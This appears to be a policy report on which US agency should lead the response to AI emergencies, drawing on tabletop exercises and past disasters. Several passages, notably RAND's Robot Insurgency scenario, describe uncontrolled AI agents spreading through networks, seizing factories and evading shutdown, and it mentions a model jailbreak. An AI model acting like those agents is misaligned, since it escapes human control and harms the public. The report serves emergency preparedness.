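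Officials might reasonably object that the threat of damages would make them hesitate in a real emergency. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But the lack of rules may also have harmed security in June. The letter contained no specific details of the government's concern, and Anthropic said that day that it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. A written account might have helped the company improve the safeguard sooner.

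## What have exercises shown?

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through what they would do in an invented crisis. These exercises are an inexpensive way to find out whether officials know whom to call and what they can order. Agencies and research groups have run many exercises on AI since 2024, and players have repeatedly struggled to get reliable facts about the AI system involved. No published exercise appears to have produced a finding that the United States lacks a lead agency for AI emergencies, but hardly any were designed to test that.

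### CISA's exercises and its playbook

In June 2024 CISA held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists met for four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. They worked through a cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system and practised sharing information about it. OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and at least nine other companies took part.

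The FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also attended, so all three lead agencies for significant cyber incidents were present. CISA's list of participants does not include the Commerce Department, whose AI testing centre was then less than a year old.

The exercise helped CISA work out whom to contact at the companies after an AI incident, and helped the companies work out whom to contact in government, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). This modest but useful result may not have lasted, because some of those contacts have probably left as CISA has shrunk.

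Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI, hosted a second exercise later that year. AI companies and businesses that use AI in critical infrastructure tested a draft playbook, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA has made the scenarios available to others, but does not appear to have published what the participants decided or where they had difficulty.

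CISA published the finished AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025, with contributions from about 150 specialists from the two exercises. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and what CISA may do with that information. A developer whose model weights had been stolen could use it, as could a company hacked by an AI agent.

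The playbook covers cyber incidents, so it would help little if a chatbot had advised a bioterrorist or an agent had filed false forms without hacking anything. The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA does cover control incidents, but no public exercise appears to have tested it.

CISA promised to update the playbook regularly, but no update appears to have followed in almost two years. CISA has moved its announcement of the playbook to an archive for content that may be out of date, though this does not mean it has withdrawn the playbook. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that experts were concerned the White House task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

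### An attack nobody could attribute

RAND has run a much larger series, called the "Day After" exercises. The format is decades old. RAND used it to study nuclear proliferation and then, in 1995, information warfare, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*.

In the AI version, 10 to 16 players spend two hours as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players discuss options and recommend a response, then learn how the crisis has developed and repeat the process.

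*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND held over two months from spring 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There are reports of similar attacks around the world, and the government does not know who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through the world's computers and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows why.

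The players' first decisions depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help even more urgently, to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess could do serious damage.

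Some steps made sense whoever was responsible. The players suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. This may be the most useful result for scenario C, because responders could start on them while investigators were still looking for the culprit.

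The players were less sure what to do once they knew it was an AI. All four groups wanted to attack the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can destroy electronics over a wide area. Players in one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications networks officials would need to coordinate a response. In two groups, the players could not agree whether to encourage civilians to destroy robots themselves.

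Players said they needed a detailed plan, written before the crisis, for finding compromised systems, tracking them and shutting them down. They thought the United States had not done the thinking such a plan requires or built the capabilities to carry it out.

### Relying on the developer for facts

RAND's European branch ran three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in collaboration with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), published in July, reports the results. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals were using a fictional frontier model, FlowGPT, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks.

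The officials had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves, so they had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. In the scenario, the government had also funded and publicly backed the developer, so acting against it would have meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. American officials could be similarly reluctant to act if the military depended on a model.

Then a competitor released the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards. The government could no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company. Officials might have known even less about this model, since its users could run it without the developer seeing what they did.

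*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, a scenario in which American players had a similar problem. In the scenario, China has decided to spend $200 billion on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person) within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that it has passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for government support.

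Neither event is an emergency of the kind in scenarios A to C, but the players had to judge technical claims that they could not easily check. They wanted the government to build its own expertise and agree on a framework for working with developers. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a major advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's usual processes.

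In Robot Insurgency, many players noted that most AI talent was in the private sector. They thought the government might need to partner with AI companies to analyse the agents quickly, and might also need information from the owners of affected networks. Anthropic's two incidents of 2026 also suggest a need for AI companies' help, since the victims seem to have depended on Anthropic for the facts.

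### Deciding that it is a crisis

In the European exercises, officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it, because nobody had agreed in advance when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. They also did not know how exposed their countries' infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, which made it hard to decide what to protect first.

American officials might do somewhat better in a cyberattack because they can use the cyber plan's severity scale, but the scale would help them less in other AI incidents.

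*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises about a biological emergency, with 119 participants, including senior government officials. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus that an AI model helped to design, which causes a pandemic, and several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

The players' recommendations depended heavily on judgments such as whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them. Responders in scenario B would face the same choice. But the players' highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning, which would help in any epidemic. That fits the argument that the country needs stronger general defences at least as much as a special plan for AI.

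The biosecurity players also discussed thresholds for escalation and deterrence. Those thresholds seem to concern conflict with other countries, so the discussion is not good evidence that American officials would be slow to recognise an emergency.

### Exercises with Congress and local responders

CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 21, 2026 exercise that included members of two House committees, one on homeland security and one on competition with China. A bipartisan group played Washington in a fictional crisis over Taiwan set in summer 2027. An AI agent, also called Red Kraken, played Beijing. CSIS had trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

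Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets, five in transport and five in areas such as stolen credentials and AI-based logistics. The American team spread its defences widely. The attacking team, Red Kraken, first concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. It then also attacked commercial logistics software. When the Americans left AI-based logistics undefended, Red Kraken began corrupting the data used to schedule cargo.

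The exercise gave legislators some practice against an opponent that adapted to their choices. It was less useful for studying a frontier AI emergency, because the players knew who their opponent was and the AI followed its instructions. CSIS concluded that Congress should fund similar exercises at CISA, the intelligence agencies, the Department of War and transport agencies.

Local responders have had some practice too. On January 30, 2025, public safety leaders, federal officials and AI experts met for a tabletop exercise at an emergency operations centre in Fairfax County, Virginia, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025). They considered how AI could delay emergency services, shut them down for long periods or make the public stop trusting them. People like these would probably run the response in the hours before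 anyone suspected AI.

The Future Society works with federal officials, congressional staff and state agencies to test how well existing AI laws would work in a national security crisis. These tests are closely related to the question of who would lead, but the organisation does not appear to have published detailed results.

No federal agency appears to have published results from an exercise in 2025 or 2026 on a stolen or escaped frontier model. Agencies may have held classified ones.

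### The companies' own rehearsals

AI companies have also been preparing for a catastrophe, though mainly for its political consequences. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. The executives thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water.

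The planning included worst-case scenarios, but it focused mainly on educating members of Congress. The executives expected a public backlash and wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to afterwards. OpenAI said its teams hold exercises on a range of scenarios and treat none of them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

Curi does not mention any government officials taking part. Companies can learn a lot by themselves, such as how quickly they can switch off a model. But unless the FBI or CISA takes part, a developer cannot find out whether the government's requests would conflict with its own plans. Companies may run more practical drills that they do not discuss with reporters.

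### Who was in charge?

The evidence for the recurring findings is uneven. The table covers the exercises with published findings that bear on them.

| Finding | Exercises that support it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the developer for facts | European exercises; Two Moonshots; partly Robot Insurgency | The most widely supported |
| Uncertain attribution | Robot Insurgency | Strong in all four runs, but from a single scenario |
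| Slow escalation | European exercises | Direct, but not from American officials |
| Unclear authority | Partly Robot Insurgency | Players were unsure how to carry out a shutdown, but the published findings say less about who could legally order one |
| Missing lead agency | None | The European players came closest, because they wanted institutions to coordinate the government's response |

The exercises produced no finding about a lead agency, but this is not evidence that the existing arrangements work. The players never have to work out which agency should call the others, or what happens if two try to take charge. In RAND's American exercises, they begin in a meeting the national security adviser has already called. In the CSIS exercise, a single team plays the whole US government.

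The question does come up in advice to individual organisations. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, runs 60-minute role-plays about AI failures. In one, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while officials are using it on a video that could have grave international consequences.

In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a set of slides for NIST's May workshop, Brennen (2026) recommends that an organisation's policy specify who makes decisions during an incident and who is accountable for the response. She also recommends a short-term containment plan for every AI system, since it can take weeks to find out why one failed. This advice is sensible for a federal plan too, but it doesn't show how federal agencies would behave.

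### How far to trust the results

An exercise's design limits what it can show. Robot Insurgency made the AI agents so widespread that some players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. It therefore reveals little about a smaller escape, which responders might still contain with a few phone calls. It also settled attribution after one week, though a real investigation might take much longer.

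RAND's researchers also influenced the findings by setting out to learn which capabilities and playbooks players would want, so it is not surprising that players asked for both. The notetakers also recorded needs that the discussion only implied. The players' request for a response plan is still worth taking seriously, but it would be stronger evidence if the researchers had not been looking for it.

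The groups were small and not very representative. About 50 people played Robot Insurgency, and 33 of them were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. In one run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior. RAND chose many of its government participants because they worked on AI or were interested in it, whereas a real Principals Committee would include people who had barely thought about the subject. Donors who support efforts to reduce AI risk also partly funded the work, although RAND says they have no influence over its findings.

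Most of the results are private. Girven, a member of RAND's team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. RAND has now run hundreds, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, but the three American reports described here cover only 20. The unpublished runs might include some in which players coped well or argued about who should lead.

Governments sometimes allow findings to be published. In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a full-day exercise that led to a public report with preliminary findings, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

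People may also act differently in a real crisis. A player can recommend an electromagnetic pulse weapon without harming anyone, but a real official would have to think about the hospitals it might disable. Real officials would also be tired and worried about their careers, and some would have spent years arguing with each other. But they would have large staffs and more than two hours.

These exercises are good at exposing gaps, though they cannot predict how well the government would respond. If a CISA official cannot name anyone to call at a developer during a friendly exercise, for example, the official will not know whom to call in a real emergency. Repeating a scenario with different players also helps to show whether a problem comes from the situation or from one group's habits, though every group may still be reacting to the same feature of the exercise's design.

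Exercises could also directly test whether having a lead agency helps. RAND plans to rerun Robot Insurgency with changes, such as giving players a way to identify the attacker quickly. Researchers could similarly name a lead agency for half the groups and leave the others to organise themselves. The players would have to represent separate agencies, and the exercise would have to start before anyone had called a meeting.

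## Does naming a lead agency in advance help?

Four past cases give some support to the assumption that naming a lead agency in advance would improve the response to an AI emergency. An agency that already had the job could start at once. But presidents and their staff often put somebody else in charge, and being named did not give an agency knowledge it lacked.

| Case | Lead named in advance | Who led in practice |
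|---|---|---|
| Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 | Coast Guard | Coast Guard, relying heavily on BP |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | HHS, then the vice president, then FEMA |
| Colonial Pipeline cyberattack, 2021 | FBI and CISA for a significant cyber incident; the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) for pipeline security | Energy Department, alongside a White House team |
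| Anthropic's Mythos model, spring 2026 | Nobody | Treasury and the White House |

### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people. Oil leaked into the Gulf of Mexico until BP stopped the flow 87 days later. The government had kept a national plan for oil spills since 1968, and the Coast Guard was the lead agency in coastal waters, so one of its admirals, Mary Landry, had legal responsibility for the federal response from the start. About ten days later, the government also appointed a national commander, Admiral Thad Allen, then head of the Coast Guard.

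Even so, there was confusion among top officials. In the U.S. Coast Guard's *National Incident Commander's Report* (2010), Allen explained that his role was nearly identical to one that HSPD-5 had given the Homeland Security Secretary seven years earlier. Nobody had reconciled the two. An oil-spill exercise in March 2010 might have exposed the problem, but no Cabinet-level leaders took part. During the spill, those leaders used Allen's main advisory body, a team from 15 agencies, for their own briefings, so he had to rely on a new group for advice.

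Under American law, the company responsible for a spill pays for the clean-up and does much of the work, while the government directs the response. Allen issued 17 directives to BP, but the government knew far less than BP about deep wells. *Stopping the Spill*, a draft staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, reports that the drilling regulator had at most five people in Houston overseeing BP's attempts to stop the leak. One of them missed more than half the meetings he was supposed to attend. When senior officials asked two of the regulator's employees what they would do if the government took over, both said they would hire a major oil company.

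Supervision improved once Energy Secretary Steven Chu brought in government scientists, who learned petroleum engineering on the job. The lead agency in scenario C would depend on the developer in much the same way, but it might not have weeks to catch up.

Allen thought the plan was sound and that its main problem was "political and social nullification". The public did not trust BP, and some state and local officials would not accept federal control. A later review, the U.S. Coast Guard's *BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Incident Specific Preparedness Review (ISPR)* (2011), was more critical of the Coast Guard. The reviewers found that its spill programme seemed to have "atrophied" over a decade, possibly because homeland security work competed for resources. Some local plans still had sections labelled "To Be Developed". But the reviewers thought the command system had worked well and that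 Coast Guard and BP staff had cooperated effectively.

### COVID-19

The law and the government's 2018 pandemic plan both made HHS the lead for public health emergencies, according to Lee, Horn and colleagues (2022), in *FEMA’s Role in the COVID-19 Federal Pandemic Response*. In late January 2020, President Trump put HHS Secretary Alex Azar in charge of a White House task force. Four weeks later he announced that Vice President Mike Pence would lead the whole response, and on March 18 he told FEMA to take over. HHS kept the public health work, and in May and June it took back much of the rest so that FEMA could prepare for hurricanes.

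FEMA had hardly prepared to lead. Two weeks before FEMA took over, it was still reporting that HHS was in charge and that FEMA was not preparing for a disaster declaration. HHS then moved eight task forces into FEMA's headquarters, where they did not fit the agency's usual structure, so two sets of teams worked in parallel. Representative Xochitl Torres Small said the late appointment had "unquestionably" put FEMA at a disadvantage. California's emergency director testified that FEMA had done its best given how late it took over.

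Early in 2020 the government brought about 1,100 Americans home from abroad and quarantined them. GAO found confusion at the first quarantine site over which agency was in charge of health and safety. Leaders of three parts of HHS each told the auditors that someone else was leading, according to Government Executive (2021). HHS had plans for such evacuations but had never practised them for a pandemic, according to The Hill's *Watchdog report faults chaotic and unsafe response to early pandemic overseas evacuations*.

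So naming a department may not be enough. If DHS became the lead for AI emergencies, a developer would still need to know which office to call, and that office would need to know it had the job.

GAO later added HHS's leadership of public health emergencies to its list of high-risk federal activities. This is strong criticism of the named lead, but it does not show that FEMA did better. FEMA (2021) assessed only FEMA's own work.

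### Colonial Pipeline

On May 7, 2021, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware. The company shut down 5,500 miles of pipeline for about a week, cutting off nearly half of the East Coast's fuel supply. PPD-41 had already made the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security leads for significant cyber incidents, and TSA was responsible for pipeline security. But the White House announced that the Energy Department was "the lead agency for incident response in this case", according to Nextgov's *Energy Department Leading White House Interagency Response to Pipeline Attack* (2021).

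Some of the leadership came from the White House. Axios' *Inside the White House response to Colonial hack* (2021) reported that homeland security adviser Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall and economic adviser Brian Deese set up an ad hoc team of senior officials. Sherwood-Randall had been deputy energy secretary under President Obama and had dealt with Colonial before, which may help explain the choice.

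Leaders of the House homeland security and transportation committees quickly wrote to the White House to ask who was responsible for what. At a hearing in June, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Cyber Threats in the Pipeline* (2021), members of both parties objected to the Energy Department's role. Eric Goldstein, who ran CISA's cybersecurity work, replied that there had been three jobs: the FBI and CISA dealt with the intrusion, the Homeland Security Secretary coordinated the national response, and Energy handled the fuel supply.

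This was a sensible division of work. Drivers mainly needed fuel, and Energy understood the fuel market. Colonial had turned down CISA's help and hired a private firm, so CISA concentrated on warning other companies and published advice with the FBI within four days. TSA would have been a weak choice to lead. Auditors had found only six people working on pipeline security there in 2019, though it later expanded the team to 34 positions.

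Officials never declared the attack a significant cyber incident. Goldstein said that a trusted firm was managing the intrusion and that the ransomware was a familiar type. But TSA's witness agreed with a committee member that the attack met the definition. If a developer assured officials that it had an AI emergency under control, they could make the same choice, and the leads named for significant incidents might never formally take charge.

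### Mythos

Nobody had the job of leading the US response when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. The company considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for a wide release, so it gave controlled access to defenders instead. That day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest banks to an urgent meeting. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that they wanted the banks to take precautions against Mythos and similar models. Many of the executives were already in Washington for another meeting, which made this one easier to arrange. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, later confirmed the meeting on television.

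The Treasury had done little on AI policy before, but it was familiar with the banks. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that financial institutions had warned Bessent that advanced models could endanger critical infrastructure, including the systems the Federal Reserve uses to move money. Bessent and Vice President JD Vance also questioned the heads of AI and technology companies about the security of their models. By June the Treasury had its clearinghouse, and Horizon Launchpad observed that few people would have predicted this role six months earlier.

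The spring response is a fair argument against naming a lead agency in advance, because a department with no assigned role reached the banks, an exposed industry, within a day. But the banks were lucky that the department's secretary was energetic and used to dealing with them, and it is less clear who would have called the water companies.

Improvising became harder in June, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) called the result a "pickup game" in which the government and the company made up the rules as they went. She had reason to stress the disorder because she was arguing for a new centre to share information about AI threats, but Commerce's 90-minute deadline and its reversal 18 days later support her description.

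No official review of the Mythos response appears to be public. The spring meetings were about attacks that might happen, so they are better evidence of who takes the initiative than of who could run a response for several weeks.

### How much four cases can prove

These cases are famous partly because their leadership was disputed or improvised, so they probably make naming a lead agency in advance look worse than it is. The Coast Guard's reviewers noted that the same oil-spill system had dealt effectively with about 1,500 incidents a year since 1990. A random sample of those incidents would make a standing lead look much more useful. But most of them were small, and an AI emergency might have more in common with Deepwater Horizon.

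The cases also differ too much for a simple comparison. The response to COVID-19 involved every state and lasted years, while Colonial's pipeline was running again in about a week. There is no way to test whether the pandemic response would have gone better with FEMA in charge from January. Many of the reviews come from agencies or officials who took part in the responses and may have understated their own mistakes.

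Still, even a few cases are enough to show that naming a lead agency in advance does not guarantee that it will lead, and that an agency nobody named can sometimes act quickly. We cannot use them to estimate how many hours or lives a designation would save in an AI emergency.

### The case for naming a lead

The most obvious benefit is speed, which would matter most against an AI agent that is copying itself. Landry knew the oil spill was her responsibility without waiting for a White House meeting.

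Naming a lead agency also gives developers one address for reports, so that a warning does not end up in a general inbox the way OpenAI's message to Australia did.

Rehearsal is probably the largest benefit, because an agency has little reason to practise a job it does not expect to have. But the right people have to attend. In 2002 the Coast Guard practised for a well blowout about 80 miles from the site of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, but mayors and other local officials did not take part, and some of their successors later resisted the plan.

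An agency with an assigned duty can more easily ask Congress for staff and money, and Congress can more easily hold it accountable. At a hearing after the Colonial attack, the House committee could question TSA and CISA about their specific responsibilities. By then, TSA had issued the first mandatory cybersecurity rules for pipelines. But accountability was limited because the FBI declined to attend.

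### The case against

The best objection to naming a lead in advance is that the right lead depends on the emergency. The Georgetown Security Studies Review essay on pandemics and AI points out that pandemic threats all involve biological agents, while AI threats are much more varied. Hersman notes that the government and AI companies have ways to share information about hacking but no established ones for biological misuse. If Trump had named a single lead in 2025, he probably would not have picked the Treasury, which proved useful the following spring.

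Presidents can also ignore the designation. Trump moved responsibility away from HHS, and Biden's staff gave the Energy Department a prominent role that wasn't in the cyber plan. But the preparation can still help. HHS's task forces moved to FEMA and kept working, and a new leader who inherits trained staff and a contact list is better off than one who starts without them.

A third danger is that naming a lead agency can make the country seem better prepared than it is. Before 2010, Congress could reasonably have believed that the country was ready for a major oil spill, because it had a law, a plan and a designated lead. But the Coast Guard's expertise was declining, partly because successful prevention left its staff with less experience of large spills. The same could happen to an AI lead that went five years without a serious emergency. Rigorous exercises would help reveal the decline,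 but officials would have to act on the results.

An early choice may be hard to undo. An agency with a new role gets staff and a budget, which it will usually defend, and congressional committees may defend them too. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, members of the committee that oversees Homeland Security argued against moving pipeline security to the Energy Department. They may well have been right, but their committee also had an interest in keeping its jurisdiction. A designation that expired after two or three years would reduce this problem, because somebody would have to justify renewing it.

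### Several leads and a rule for choosing

A middle option is to name several lead agencies and decide in advance which one takes charge in each kind of emergency. Oil-spill planners already do this, with the Coast Guard generally leading on the coast and the Environmental Protection Agency inland. The rule works well because responders usually know the spill's location from the first report.

A rule for AI emergencies would be harder to write. It should base the choice of lead agency on what is in immediate danger, such as a hospital network, the payment system or people's health. Responders could see that more easily than who or what was responsible, which investigators might need days to find out. If several things were in danger at once, a White House official chosen beforehand could pick the lead agency.

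One agency could take every first call and lead until another took over under the rule. Developers would have a single contact, and that agency would not have to be the best choice for every emergency. Hersman notes that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has proposed a "federal fusion point for AI risk information". Such an office could be the contact, but it would need authority to start the response as well as collect warnings.

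The handover would be the weak point. FEMA took over the pandemic response without having planned to lead it, so each possible lead would need to practise taking over a case from the first lead. The agencies would also need to explain the arrangement clearly. At the Colonial hearing, Goldstein could reasonably describe three parallel jobs, but the White House had already told the public that Energy was the lead.

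This approach would suit AI better than a single permanent lead, provided the rule was short enough for officials to apply quickly outside working hours. A president could still choose a different lead, but until then the agencies would know who was in charge.

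## Which agency should lead?

If one agency takes the first call in every AI emergency, Homeland Security is probably the best choice, but it would need the Commerce Department's AI testers working with it from the first hour. No candidate does well on all five of the most important criteria: technical knowledge of AI, legal authority, the ability to work around the clock, the trust of developers and the public, and coverage of the three scenarios.

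### Two jobs that proposals often merge

"Leading on AI risk" can mean two different jobs. A standing expert tests models, follows the research, knows the people at each developer and can tell the rest of the government what a system is able to do. An emergency manager is available at any hour, gets the right agencies and companies talking, and keeps going until the emergency is over. The manager may have to make decisions within hours on incomplete information, while an expert might reasonably spend a month on one test.

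Some of the apparent disagreement about who should lead comes from treating these jobs as one. For example, CNAS's November 2025 recommendation that Commerce's testing centre (then CAISI, now CAISSI) become the "interagency lead for AI risks" was among its ideas for helping the government understand AI, though it sounded like a plan for running emergencies. For incident response, CNAS wanted to update CISA's playbooks and have CISA lead exercises, with the testing centre giving technical advice.

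CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) lead preparations for AI emergencies. It also suggested that either the Commerce Department's testing centre or its export control bureau could receive sensitive reports from developers and pass them to an agency such as DHS. The two think tanks therefore disagree less than their main recommendations imply.

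### Homeland Security, with CISA and FEMA

CSET argues that DHS already knows how to prepare for emergencies, and that one caused by AI may spread across industries, perhaps from a cloud company to hospitals and then to banks. DHS coordinates the agencies responsible for each critical industry, so it would already know which ones to call as the damage spread.

DHS also has useful legal powers. Its secretary is the default coordinator for emergencies nobody planned for, and can declare a significant cyber incident before any damage occurs. CISA helps victims of cyberattacks, FEMA coordinates disaster aid, and both have staff on duty at all hours. At least one of them has a role in each of the three scenarios, though that role is small in scenario A once the developer has secured its network.

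DHS's obvious weakness as lead agency is its limited technical knowledge. CSET accepts that DHS and its partner agencies need more AI expertise, and CISA is short of staff. But DHS could borrow AI experts from Commerce much more easily than Commerce could build a national emergency organisation, provided the two departments arranged this beforehand.

Trust is harder to judge. CISA has worked with technology companies on a voluntary basis for years, but its parent department also enforces immigration law. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* describes AI developers' staff as mostly foreign nationals. Some of them might hesitate to call a department that could affect whether they can stay in the country.

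### CAISSI

CNAS called the testing centre the "natural hub" for AI expertise. Many agencies need deep technical knowledge for their AI work, but it is scarce, so it makes sense to concentrate some of it in one place. Testing American models before release also gives the government advance notice of abilities that first appear in the leading models and soon spread to cheaper, foreign and open ones.

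Developers seem to value the centre. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic said that working with the centre and its British counterpart had helped them find weaknesses in their defences against jailbreaks. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to the Trump administration, wants the centre to be a "technical strike team" for other agencies and the industry's "front door" to government. The institute gives the example of distillation, where the intelligence agencies can disrupt the attackers but have few regular contacts with the companies under attack.

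CAISI could not run an emergency response at its present size. It has 20 to 30 full-time employees. Keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes about five people, allowing for weekends, holidays and illness, so three desks would take up at least half its staff. It also relies on voluntary agreements and cannot order a developer to do anything.

More money would help the centre. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) puts its funding at roughly $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for the British institute. CNAS has recommended $59.2 million, and the America First Policy Institute $50 million to $100 million. *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends at least $84 million.

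Hiring would still be difficult. The highest salary in the government's 2025 budget for AI evaluations was $164,000, while OpenAI was offering up to $370,000 plus shares for a job on its evaluation team.

A better reason not to give CAISI the emergency job is that it might lose the developers' trust. CNAS describes a report that one leading developer's lawyers advised it against working with the government on assessments of weapons risks, because this could lead to liability or regulation. If the office that tests a company's models could also take charge when one of them escaped, the lawyers would probably be even more careful about what the testers saw.

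### The NSA and the Department of War

Trump's June directives favoured the NSA, which has some of the government's best hacking experts, works around the clock and is used to handling secrets. Its director also commands US Cyber Command, as Horizon Launchpad notes. One officer could therefore oversee both the search for a stolen model abroad and an operation to disrupt the computers running it, which would help greatly in scenario A.

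OpenAI wanted a civilian agency instead. On June 2, the day Trump signed the order, it published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which asks Congress to make CAISI the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. The centre would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but could not approve or block their release. OpenAI argued that decisions about frontier AI need public accountability, transparency and independent oversight, which are difficult to provide inside an intelligence agency.

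OpenAI executive Chris Lehane also said CAISI already had "sophisticated testing" and a close relationship with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). The disagreement was fairly mild, since OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the order "gets the balance right".

OpenAI has an interest in who tests its models. Under its plan, a developer could release a model without penalty if the testers missed their deadline. The plan is about who should be the standing expert and does not name an emergency manager.

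The case for a civilian emergency manager is stronger than OpenAI's argument for one. Much of the work in scenario C would take place inside American companies, where the military has little authority. The Department of War is also still in a legal dispute with Anthropic, so Anthropic's engineers might not want to call the department first.

The NSA could be useful without leading the domestic response. Its AI Security Center already works with Commerce's testers on evaluations, according to press reports that Horizon cites. That is a good reason to make the NSA a second source of expertise, especially on foreign threats, but not to put it in charge.

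### The FBI

None of these proposals would put the FBI in overall charge, although it has a better claim than most agencies. It already leads the investigation of significant cyber incidents and the law enforcement response to biological attacks. It can apply for warrants and has agents available across the country at any hour. Victims may well contact the police anyway, as Hugging Face did after OpenAI's models broke in, according to CNAS.

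Scenario C is the difficult one, because there may be no criminal and the developer's lawyers might stop its engineers from speaking freely to investigators. The FBI could promise to separate technical help from any criminal case, but it would struggle to keep that promise if the engineers revealed evidence of a crime.

This matters much less in scenario A, where the developer is plainly the victim. The FBI could be the best agency to lead for the first few days after a theft, while investigators might still catch an insider.

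### A White House office

Only the White House can quickly settle a dispute between two cabinet departments. CNAS proposed that the National Security Council and the White House science office jointly lead a working group on AI and national security. It would resemble the Cyber Response Group, which meets regularly to deal with coordination problems before they become emergencies. In September 2026, Cilluffo and Sellers called for clear accountability in federal AI leadership (*The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*). Naming one senior official could help provide it.

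The obvious candidate is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who already chairs the Super Intelligence Force. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the role would put him in charge of broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. In late November he was also given the job of running the National Cyber Director's office while Kirsten Davies seeks Senate confirmation to lead it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*).

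Having one person in all these roles could save a lot of phone calls in an emergency. But Clayton would be extremely busy, and he is due to give up the cyber job if the Senate confirms Davies.

Some of the public might also object to an intelligence chief running a domestic emergency. Trump has promised that the task force will consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), and this consultation may ease those objections a little.

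White House offices are also small, and a new president can reorganise or neglect them. An office that looks strong in December 2026 may no longer exist in 2029. These offices are better suited to settling disputes than to running a response for several weeks.

### Hersman's fusion centre

Rebecca Hersman, a researcher at GovAI who used to run the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposed an AI Threat Fusion Center in July 2026. The center would address cases in which a developer notices a customer asking strange questions about a germ but doesn't know that they match a foreign weapons programme, while an intelligence agency knows about the programme but can't see the questions.

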